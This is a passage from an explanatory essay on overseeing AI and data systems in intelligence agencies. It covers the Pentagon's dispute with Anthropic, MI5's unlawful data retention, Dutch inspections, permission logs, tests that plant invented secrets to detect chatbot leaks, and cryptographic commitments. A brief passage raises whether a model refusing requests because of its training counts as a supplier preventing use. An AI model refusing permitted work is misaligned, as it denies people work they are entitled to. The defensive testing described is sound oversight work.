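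Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and by September the department had almost finished moving its classified work to other companies' models. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said that cleared OpenAI staff would be involved. After criticism, it announced added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services under the agreement without a further contract change.

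The June memorandum strengthened the government's position by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system that Americans depend on for their missions. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions let an agency keep working with a company, whereas Biden's waivers let it skip a safeguard. The public text does not specify whether, when a model refuses a request because of its training, that counts as the company preventing its use.

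The government has a good case against letting a supplier switch off a system during an operation. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a company that misunderstands a secret mission could endanger the people on it. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" lets the agency's lawyers decide most of what it means. John Yoo's opinions on warrantless surveillance and the FBI's treatment of its participants filter show how much can depend on a legal interpretation that few outsiders know about.

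Anthropic's two exceptions would have set limits beyond the law, but they would not have given the company the information to detect a violation. A company also answers to its owners rather than the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants expedited clearances or one-time briefings to help leading AI companies and researchers identify foreign threats, but the proposal does not cover how the agencies use a company's models.

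### An update to Hobbs's tool

Suppose the company behind Hobbs's phone-ranking tool sends the agency version 5. In tests it finds 60 of 100 known smugglers, where version 4 found 50, but it also gives higher scores to people who phone Yemen. The agency installs it on a Friday, and on Monday Hobbs sees a list of fifty numbers, as usual.

| Document | What it would record | Who would normally see it |
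|---|---|---|
| Contract file | The company's notice of a material change and the agency's approval | The contracting officer and the agency's engineers |
| Performance evaluation under the 2026 act | How many smugglers version 5 finds, and its effect on people who phone Yemen if someone tests for it | The agency's engineers and managers; the inspector general on request |
| ODNI's central register | The tool, and perhaps its new version | Staff across the intelligence agencies, unless the entry is in a separate register |
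| High-impact inventory under the 2024 framework (rescinded) | The tool, if the agency classed it as high-impact | The national security adviser |
| Advance report on novel AI (proposed for 2027) | Probably nothing, because the agency already ranks phone numbers | The intelligence committees |

The contract file is the most likely place to find the change, but only if the company and the agency agree that it is "material", a word the June memorandum doesn't define. The company may describe version 5 as a routine improvement. ODNI's rule on 30 days' notice of disruptive changes probably wouldn't apply, because this change looks like an improvement.

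No overseer outside the agency would automatically receive a report of the change. The agency's inspector general could obtain the test results but would first have to know that a new version existed. A lawyer would probably hear of the Yemen effect only if an engineer recognised that it raised a legal question. NSA staff failed to recognise such a question in 2006, when they described the alert list to the NSA's lawyers.

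The 2024 framework might not have helped much either. Hobbs looks into each number before she recommends an investigation, so the agency could argue that the score is not a "principal basis" for any decision and the tool is therefore not high-impact. But the tool's list determines whom she examines and in what order, so it can shape hundreds of decisions about whom to investigate even if a person makes every final choice.

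### Exemptions, waivers and public inventories

Critics had warned about exemptions before President Biden signed his memorandum. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the definition of a national security system is so broad that it could cover domestic surveillance and immigration enforcement as well as military targeting. An agency could avoid the stricter civilian rules by putting a tool in that category. The article proposes that agencies justify each designation in writing and that another office, such as ODNI, review it.

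Waivers raise a similar problem because the chief AI officers who granted them also had to promote AI. They could keep renewing a waiver, so a temporary exception could last as long as the tool. But some waivers are sensible. If kidnappers speak a rare dialect, an agency may need an untested translation model the same afternoon, and a rule without exceptions would force it to either break the rule or miss a message. A good waiver system would record how often agencies need such waivers and require someone other than the chief AI officer to approve each renewal.

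Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and Just Security recommends that intelligence agencies move closer to this practice. It proposes complete internal inventories, declassification reviews of key documents, and annual public reports that give error rates and list who may use each system. It cites the FBI's system for processing and scoring tips from the public, which used AI even though the bureau's published privacy assessment did not mention AI.

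The main objection is that public inventories would expose sources and methods. If an inventory listed a model that translates a dialect with 5,000 speakers, those speakers would learn that an agency is listening to them. Even a vague entry can be revealing if it appears a month after a foreign navy changes its radios. Publishing error rates is riskier still, since smugglers who learned that Hobbs's tool misses most fishing boats would start using them. Just Security accepts that some operational details must stay secret, and suggests unclassified summaries where redactions would make a document unintelligible.

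The objection is a convincing reason not to publish detailed entries and error rates, but it doesn't justify withholding the full inventory from the intelligence committees, whose members already receive more sensitive secrets. It is also a weak argument against publishing totals. If an agency disclosed that it had 40 high-impact systems and had waived a testing requirement for 35 of them, a senator would know what to ask about at the next closed hearing, without the disclosure telling a smuggler anything useful.

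## Ways to show overseers how a system works

Even senators who know what to ask need someone who can check the answers. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada let overseers inspect intelligence agencies' computer systems, and Britain also has a panel of scientists to help its inspectors. Most of the faults these overseers have made public concern older software and databases, but the same methods can work for AI.

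### MI5's undeleted data

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees surveillance by the intelligence agencies and the police. Since 2018, a minister and one of the commissioner's judges have both had to approve most surveillance warrants for MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 must delete the data it collects when the data is no longer needed, and the minister may issue a warrant only if satisfied that the agency has proper safeguards.

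MI5 stored and analysed some of this material in an ordinary IT system, not an AI one, known publicly only as the "technology environment". The fullest account of what went wrong is *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. On 18 November 2014, an internal minute recorded that MI5 was keeping a vast amount of data it didn't need. Eight days later, the commissioner then responsible for interception inspected MI5 and concluded that its compliance was good. By 2016, staff were worried about data in "ungoverned spaces", and an undated paper compared much of the environment to the "wild west".

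In October 2018 MI5's board learned that its systems were not handling data lawfully. A board paper warned that the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, might refuse new warrants until MI5 fixed the problem. That month, MI5 told the Home Office, the ministry responsible for it, that MI5 did not need to brief Fulford because the risk had moved from red to amber. On 31 January 2019, a week after a board committee had decided to inform him, MI5's deputy head wrote to him that introducing the new surveillance law had "gone well so far". Fulford did not learn of the problem until February.

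Fulford's inspectors arrived on 18 March and stayed for five days. On 5 April he ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully, and warned that his judges would probably refuse future warrants unless MI5 could show it would handle new material properly. After three more inspections, his office accepted in October that MI5 had adequate arrangements, although MI5 had only begun deleting the old data.

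Liberty and Privacy International, the campaign groups that brought the case, argued that oversight had failed because it depended on MI5 to report its own faults. The tribunal disagreed, blaming MI5 for not following the law and treating Fulford's response as evidence that the safeguards worked. His response is convincing evidence of what a commissioner can do once he knows of a problem, but it doesn't show how he would find one. Once his inspectors were told where to look, they needed less than three weeks to establish what earlier inspections had missed for four years, though they had had the power to look all along.

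From December 2016, MI5's reports to the Home Office listed a red risk that the agency was breaking the law on handling information. The official in charge took "risk" to mean something that hadn't happened yet, and never asked which legal duties were in question. The tribunal found that the Home Office had not made adequate enquiries, and that warrants issued from late 2014 to April 2019 were unlawful because the safeguards were not in place.

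### Scientists on the inspection team

The commissioner's office, IPCO, has a Technology Advisory Panel, a small group that includes academics, former spies and technical experts, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that panel members joined inspections at MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS and the signals agency GCHQ in 2024. They went mainly to advise on technology and to learn how the agencies work. A computer scientist on such a visit may think to ask whether a deletion program also deletes the backup copies.

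IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* explains that the panel's advice "cannot constrain any decision" by the judges. But the people it advises can refuse a warrant, so an agency has a strong reason to answer the panel's questions. America's inspectors general and PCLOB can only make recommendations.

In 2024 IPCO also defined which AI it would examine. The definition covers tools that help an agency apply for warrants, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or manage how it shares and deletes them. It includes AI features inside ordinary commercial software, which the FBI has trouble finding in its own purchases. Inspectors now use this definition in their inspections, and the panel has published a framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate choice for a task. The technology chapter of IPCO's annual report contains no findings about a particular AI tool, so there is little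 public evidence yet that these inspections can catch a faulty one.

The commissioner's funding and access to documents are also less secure than they appear. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the government did not release them until September 2024. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

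### Inspectors inside Dutch systems

The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, relies less on what the agencies choose to report. Its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) covers how the civilian and military intelligence services process bulk datasets, large collections of personal data mostly about people the services aren't investigating and never will investigate. CTIVD's inspectors worked in the services' systems, where they read internal papers and requests for permission. They then questioned staff and followed a sample of datasets from arrival to deletion.

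They found several cases in which staff could reach restricted data without permission, most of which the services had already discovered and reported. They also found that secrecy had weakened the controls. Some older datasets, mainly at the military service, had not gone through the joint procedure for identifying bulk data, partly because of compartments. The special rules on access and deletion don't apply to a dataset unless someone labels it as bulk data.

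The finding most relevant to AI concerns what the services called "support" work, which includes using bulk data to improve models or applications. Some departments had decided the rules didn't cover this work, so they set no access levels and ignored the time limits. CTIVD ruled this unlawful but accepted that people were reasonably protected because few staff had access. An inspector who looked only at analysts' searches would have missed the problem, because developers use the data before an analyst sees the tool.

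CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III*, a progress report on the 2017 intelligence law, included a sample check of automated analysis. CTIVD (2021) examined automated tools for searching open sources, including the reliability of their data. In the 2026 review, CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms in the cases it sampled. This is only mildly reassuring because the sampled searches were mostly for particular details, such as a phone number.

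Inspection doesn't guarantee that the services will fix the problems inspectors find. Bits of Freedom counted thirteen recommendations in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) and complained that the services had fallen short before. A government bill would let the services collect data on people they consider a threat without prior permission, according to Dutch News' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026). In October 2026 CTIVD and the commission that checks surveillance requests in advance called the bill unbalanced. If fewer requests need prior approval, oversight will depend more on inspectors finding mistakes afterwards.

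Canada's national security review agency, NSIRA, has set up the broadest review of AI itself, the *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), which was still in progress in December 2025. NSIRA can demand access to systems and in some cases inspect them independently, according to BABL AI's *Canada’s Spy Watchdog Reviews AI Use Across National Security Agencies*. It also notified agencies that people don't usually associate with national security about the review. A review covering several agencies could examine a borrowed tool like the DEA's at both the agency that lends it and the agency that borrows it.

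### Logs that record permission

CTIVD found that logs showed who had queried which data, but inspectors couldn't reliably tell whether someone had been entitled to the data at the time, because authorisation rules changed and staff moved between departments. Suppose a Dutch analyst's permission to use a restricted dataset runs out on 1 March, she opens the dataset on 3 March, and her manager renews her permission on 10 April. An auditor who checks in June finds her name in the log and on the current list of authorised staff, and sees no sign that she lacked permission on 3 March.

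A complete log has to record the user's permissions at the time of each search, along with the question, the data searched and the result. If the system uses a language model, the log also has to record the model's version, its standing instructions and the passages the system retrieved. An overseer can then reconstruct any past answer. The Dutch services are extending their logs and building software that ties access to the expiry date of each permission.

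It also matters which program writes the log. If the program that fetched messages for the FBI's participants filter had kept its own log, it would probably have recorded those searches, whatever the bureau called them. A log kept by the NSA's databases would have missed the alert list, which ran before the records reached them. Somebody therefore has to list every process that touches the data before deciding where to put the logs.

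A full log is a dangerous secret, since it shows what an agency wants to know across many compartments. But most of it can stay inside those compartments. A program in each one could compare searches with permissions and send out only the exceptions, such as "14 searches in March without valid permission". An overseer would need to open those 14, and also a random sample of the rest in case the program had a fault.

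### Tests with invented secrets

An agency can assign security-cleared evaluators from outside the engineering team to test Hobbs's tool on solved smuggling cases and give only the scores to a committee. The committee would learn that the tool misses half of known smugglers, but it wouldn't see any names. The evaluators have to keep the cases from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the tool to pass, and use new cases in later rounds.

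The same method can test whether software follows the law. At MI5, an inspector could have stored ten dummy files with a one-month limit and checked after two months whether they had been deleted. This test would also have exposed the coding error that stopped automatic deletion at the FBI. At the NSA, a tester could have asked staff to put an unapproved number on the alert list by the usual route. Staff would have added it, although according to the agency's reports to the court they would have refused. The tester could have discovered this misdescription without understanding the rest of the system.

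A tester could also use invented secrets to detect a chatbot's leaks from compartments she can't enter. For example, she could write a false report that the freighter Halcyon has a cook named Osric Pell and have an official file it in a compartment closed to her. She then logs in with her own access and asks about the crew. If the answer mentions Pell, the chatbot's access filter has failed, and she has found this out without reading a real secret.

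If 300 questions of this kind produce no leak, she can be 95% confident that the system leaks on fewer than 1% of similar questions. Someone has to remove the false report afterwards, or an analyst may start looking for Pell. The test doesn't cover real documents that an official has marked too loosely. It also can't show whether the agency was entitled to its data. To check that, an overseer needs a description of where the data came from.

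### A version that more people can read

Overseers can learn much of what they need to know about a tool without seeing its most secret part. Engineers could write two versions of each entry in the tool's records, as in these invented examples for Hobbs's phone-ranking tool.

| In the compartment | At a lower classification |
|---|---|
| A named phone company has sent no records since 4 March | One data source has been missing since early March |
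| The tool finds 3 of 30 known smugglers on fishing boats from a named port | The tool finds about a tenth of known smugglers in one group |
| The training cases come from a named operation against callers to Yemen | Most training cases involve one country, so scores for its callers may be too high |

The lower version omits the company, the port and the operation but still lists the faults. A lawyer or committee aide who reads the third entry knows to ask for a bias test. The paper on phone records that members of Congress could read in 2011 was too short to include entries like these.

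Such records are useful only if people can find them. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), a report by New Zealand's intelligence watchdog, found that guidance on AI was spread across the two agencies' document systems. Horsley wanted one current, authoritative source for each tool, which would help the agencies' own lawyers and managers as well as his office. He was reassured that neither agency relied on AI outputs for decisions, and he wanted to build procedures for independent oversight into the systems while adoption was still early.

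Horsley's public summary leaves out technical capabilities, so its readers can't judge individual tools. CTIVD disclosed more in 2026. It described some working methods only in general terms, but it published every unlawful or careless act it had found and produced no secret version. Its subject was easier to discuss openly, because a missed deletion date reveals little about a spy's methods.

The writer of the shorter version might remove the one detail that matters. "The system checks incoming records against a list of numbers" would have been true of the alert list, but it leaves out that some of the numbers were unapproved. Someone who has read both versions should confirm that the shorter one would lead a reader to the same conclusion, much as the NSA's verification procedure brings in people who know the facts. An adversary who collected two years of individually harmless entries might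 also work out which boats the tool misses, so the shorter version would usually still need to be classified.

### Proving a rule without revealing it

Cryptography lets overseers check some facts without reading the secret. Suppose a court approves a written rule for Hobbs's tool, under which each night call counts twice. The agency adds a long random number to the text and runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. If anyone changes "twice" to "three times", the string will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same string.

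The agency can make a cryptographic commitment to its rule by running the rule and a random number through a hash function, which produces a string. It gives the court this string on 1 March. In September, an auditor visits the agency, reads the rule and the random number, and runs the hash function herself. If her string matches the court's, the rule has not changed since March. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the rule. Without it, someone who suspected that the rule counted each night call between one and ten times could hash all ten versions and see which one matched.

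Other kinds of commitment let the agency prove something about hidden contents without revealing them. Suppose the court has approved three phone numbers, and the agency claims that both numbers on its alert list are among them. Each commitment is like a sealed envelope, and the agency can show that two envelopes contain the same number without opening either.

1. The agency seals the three approved numbers in one row. In a second row it seals the two numbers on the alert list and the approved number left over.
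2. It seals three more envelopes with the same numbers in a random order.
3. The court tosses a coin. On heads, the agency has to match the new envelopes to the first row, and on tails to the second.
4. They repeat this with new envelopes each time.

If the alert list contains an unapproved number, the rows differ and the new envelopes can't match both. The agency then has at most a 50% chance of passing each round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. If it passes, the court learns that the alert list contains only approved numbers, without seeing any of them. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, and practical systems use faster versions. The NSA could not have passed this test in January 2009, because most of the numbers on its alert list were unapproved.

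Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using such methods for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). An organisation could show that it had fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. Ed Felten, a co-author, later served on PCLOB. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues designed a system for sealed surveillance orders in ordinary federal courts. Judges, investigators and companies publish commitments to what they have done and prove that their actions are consistent with one another. The courts can also add up their figures without revealing them to each other. The researchers' prototype could handle the federal courts' workload.

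For a learned model, the agency can commit to the file of weights. The string would have changed when version 5 of Hobbs's tool arrived, so an overseer would have known about the update even if the company had called it routine. But the string doesn't show what the update did, and proving that a particular answer came from a large model takes far more computing than producing the answer.

More fundamentally, these proofs show only that the agency's files agree with each other, not that the rule is lawful or that no other program is running. The NSA's lawyers believed that the court's test did not apply to the alert list, so they would have had no reason to offer a proof about it, and someone who understood the system would have had to ask for one.

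### A stronger board

In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published by Just Security during the Biden administration, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey proposed that Congress either strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) or create a new oversight authority covering all AI in national security systems. PCLOB deals only with counterterrorism, so it can't examine a tool that looks for foreign spies.

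The new overseer would have a right of access to training data, tests and models. It could subpoena documents from AI companies through the Attorney General, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can. A senior official in each agency would have to tell it about every existing or planned AI system. All its members would work full-time, whereas only the chair does at PCLOB, and some would have expertise in machine learning. In 2023, PCLOB identified only one of its 25 staff as a technologist.

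The duty to notify is the best part of the plan because it gives inspectors a list of systems to start from. MI5's commissioner had inspectors but didn't know where to send them. The right to models and training data is less certain to help. PCLOB had years of briefings and demonstrations on XKEYSCORE, but according to Travis LeBlanc it failed to examine the algorithms. Experiments on planted flaws also suggest that auditors can sometimes do as well by querying a model as they can with access to its weights.

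Under the plan, the new body could recommend that an agency stop using a system, but the agency could refuse. MI5 moved quickly in 2019 because it needed warrants from the judges who were criticising it. In the United States, the FISC has similar power over surveillance that needs its approval. Giving the court a cleared technologist who could inspect systems, which its present advisers can't do, might therefore achieve more than a larger board. The technologist would be of little use for collection under Executive Order 12333, which the court doesn't supervise, so a board would still have a role there.

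### The risk of adding readers

The security objection is that any of these overseers could be a spy or lose a laptop. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a compartment has a one in 2,000 chance of betraying it in a given year. With 200 people inside, the chance that at least one betrays it is 9.5%. Adding five overseers raises that chance to 9.7%. That seems a small added risk to accept for catching a fault like MI5's, which made more than four years of warrants unlawful.

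But the calculation assigns an overseer the same risk as any other reader, and some overseers could do much more damage. An inspector who works across ten compartments can betray all ten, while an analyst can betray only one. If a new board kept a list of every agency's AI tools and their known faults, foreign spies would try very hard to get it, because it would show them how to evade American intelligence.

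This is a good reason to design access carefully. Inspectors can work in the agency's rooms and on its systems, as the Dutch do, and take away only their findings. Testers can use invented secrets so that they don't need access to real ones. The board's central list could give each tool's name, general purpose and a contact, while the agency keeps the record of the tool's faults. A few people would still need broad access to investigate problems that cross compartments, but the agency already trusts managers and engineers in each compartment with the same secrets.

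### Overseers who defend the agency

The other objection is that access makes overseers more sympathetic to the agencies. Overseers spend their days with the staff they are checking, hear about the attacks those staff prevented, and can't discuss any of it with outside critics. Some used to work for the agencies. Patel and Toomey warn that civil liberties offices inside agencies are especially likely to give way to the people around them.

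MI5's history gives the objection some support. In December 2013 a commissioner told the agency that some of its retention periods were too long and some of its deletion was inadequate. MI5 was planning a large reform, and he added that it would be "totally impractical" to expect major changes to its systems in the meantime. He may have been right, but five years later MI5's board was still hearing that the agency had no proper system for deleting data.

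Other overseers have gained deep access and stayed independent. CTIVD's inspectors work inside Dutch systems and still publicly call the services' conduct unlawful. Jack Goldsmith supported much of the President's Surveillance Program and objected to it only after learning how it worked. An overseer who knows more may also defend an agency because it deserves defending, as PCLOB's staff arguably did when they credited the FBI with better compliance. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a defence is deserved when overseers publish the numbers and reasoning behind their judgement, and when a dissenting colleague can publish too.

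Patel and Toomey favour renewable six-year terms because oversight board members need time to learn complicated systems. Most PCLOB members had stayed for about three years. But a member who hopes for a second term has to please the president, who also runs the agencies. A single, longer term would give members the same time to learn without that incentive, provided the president could not dismiss them early.
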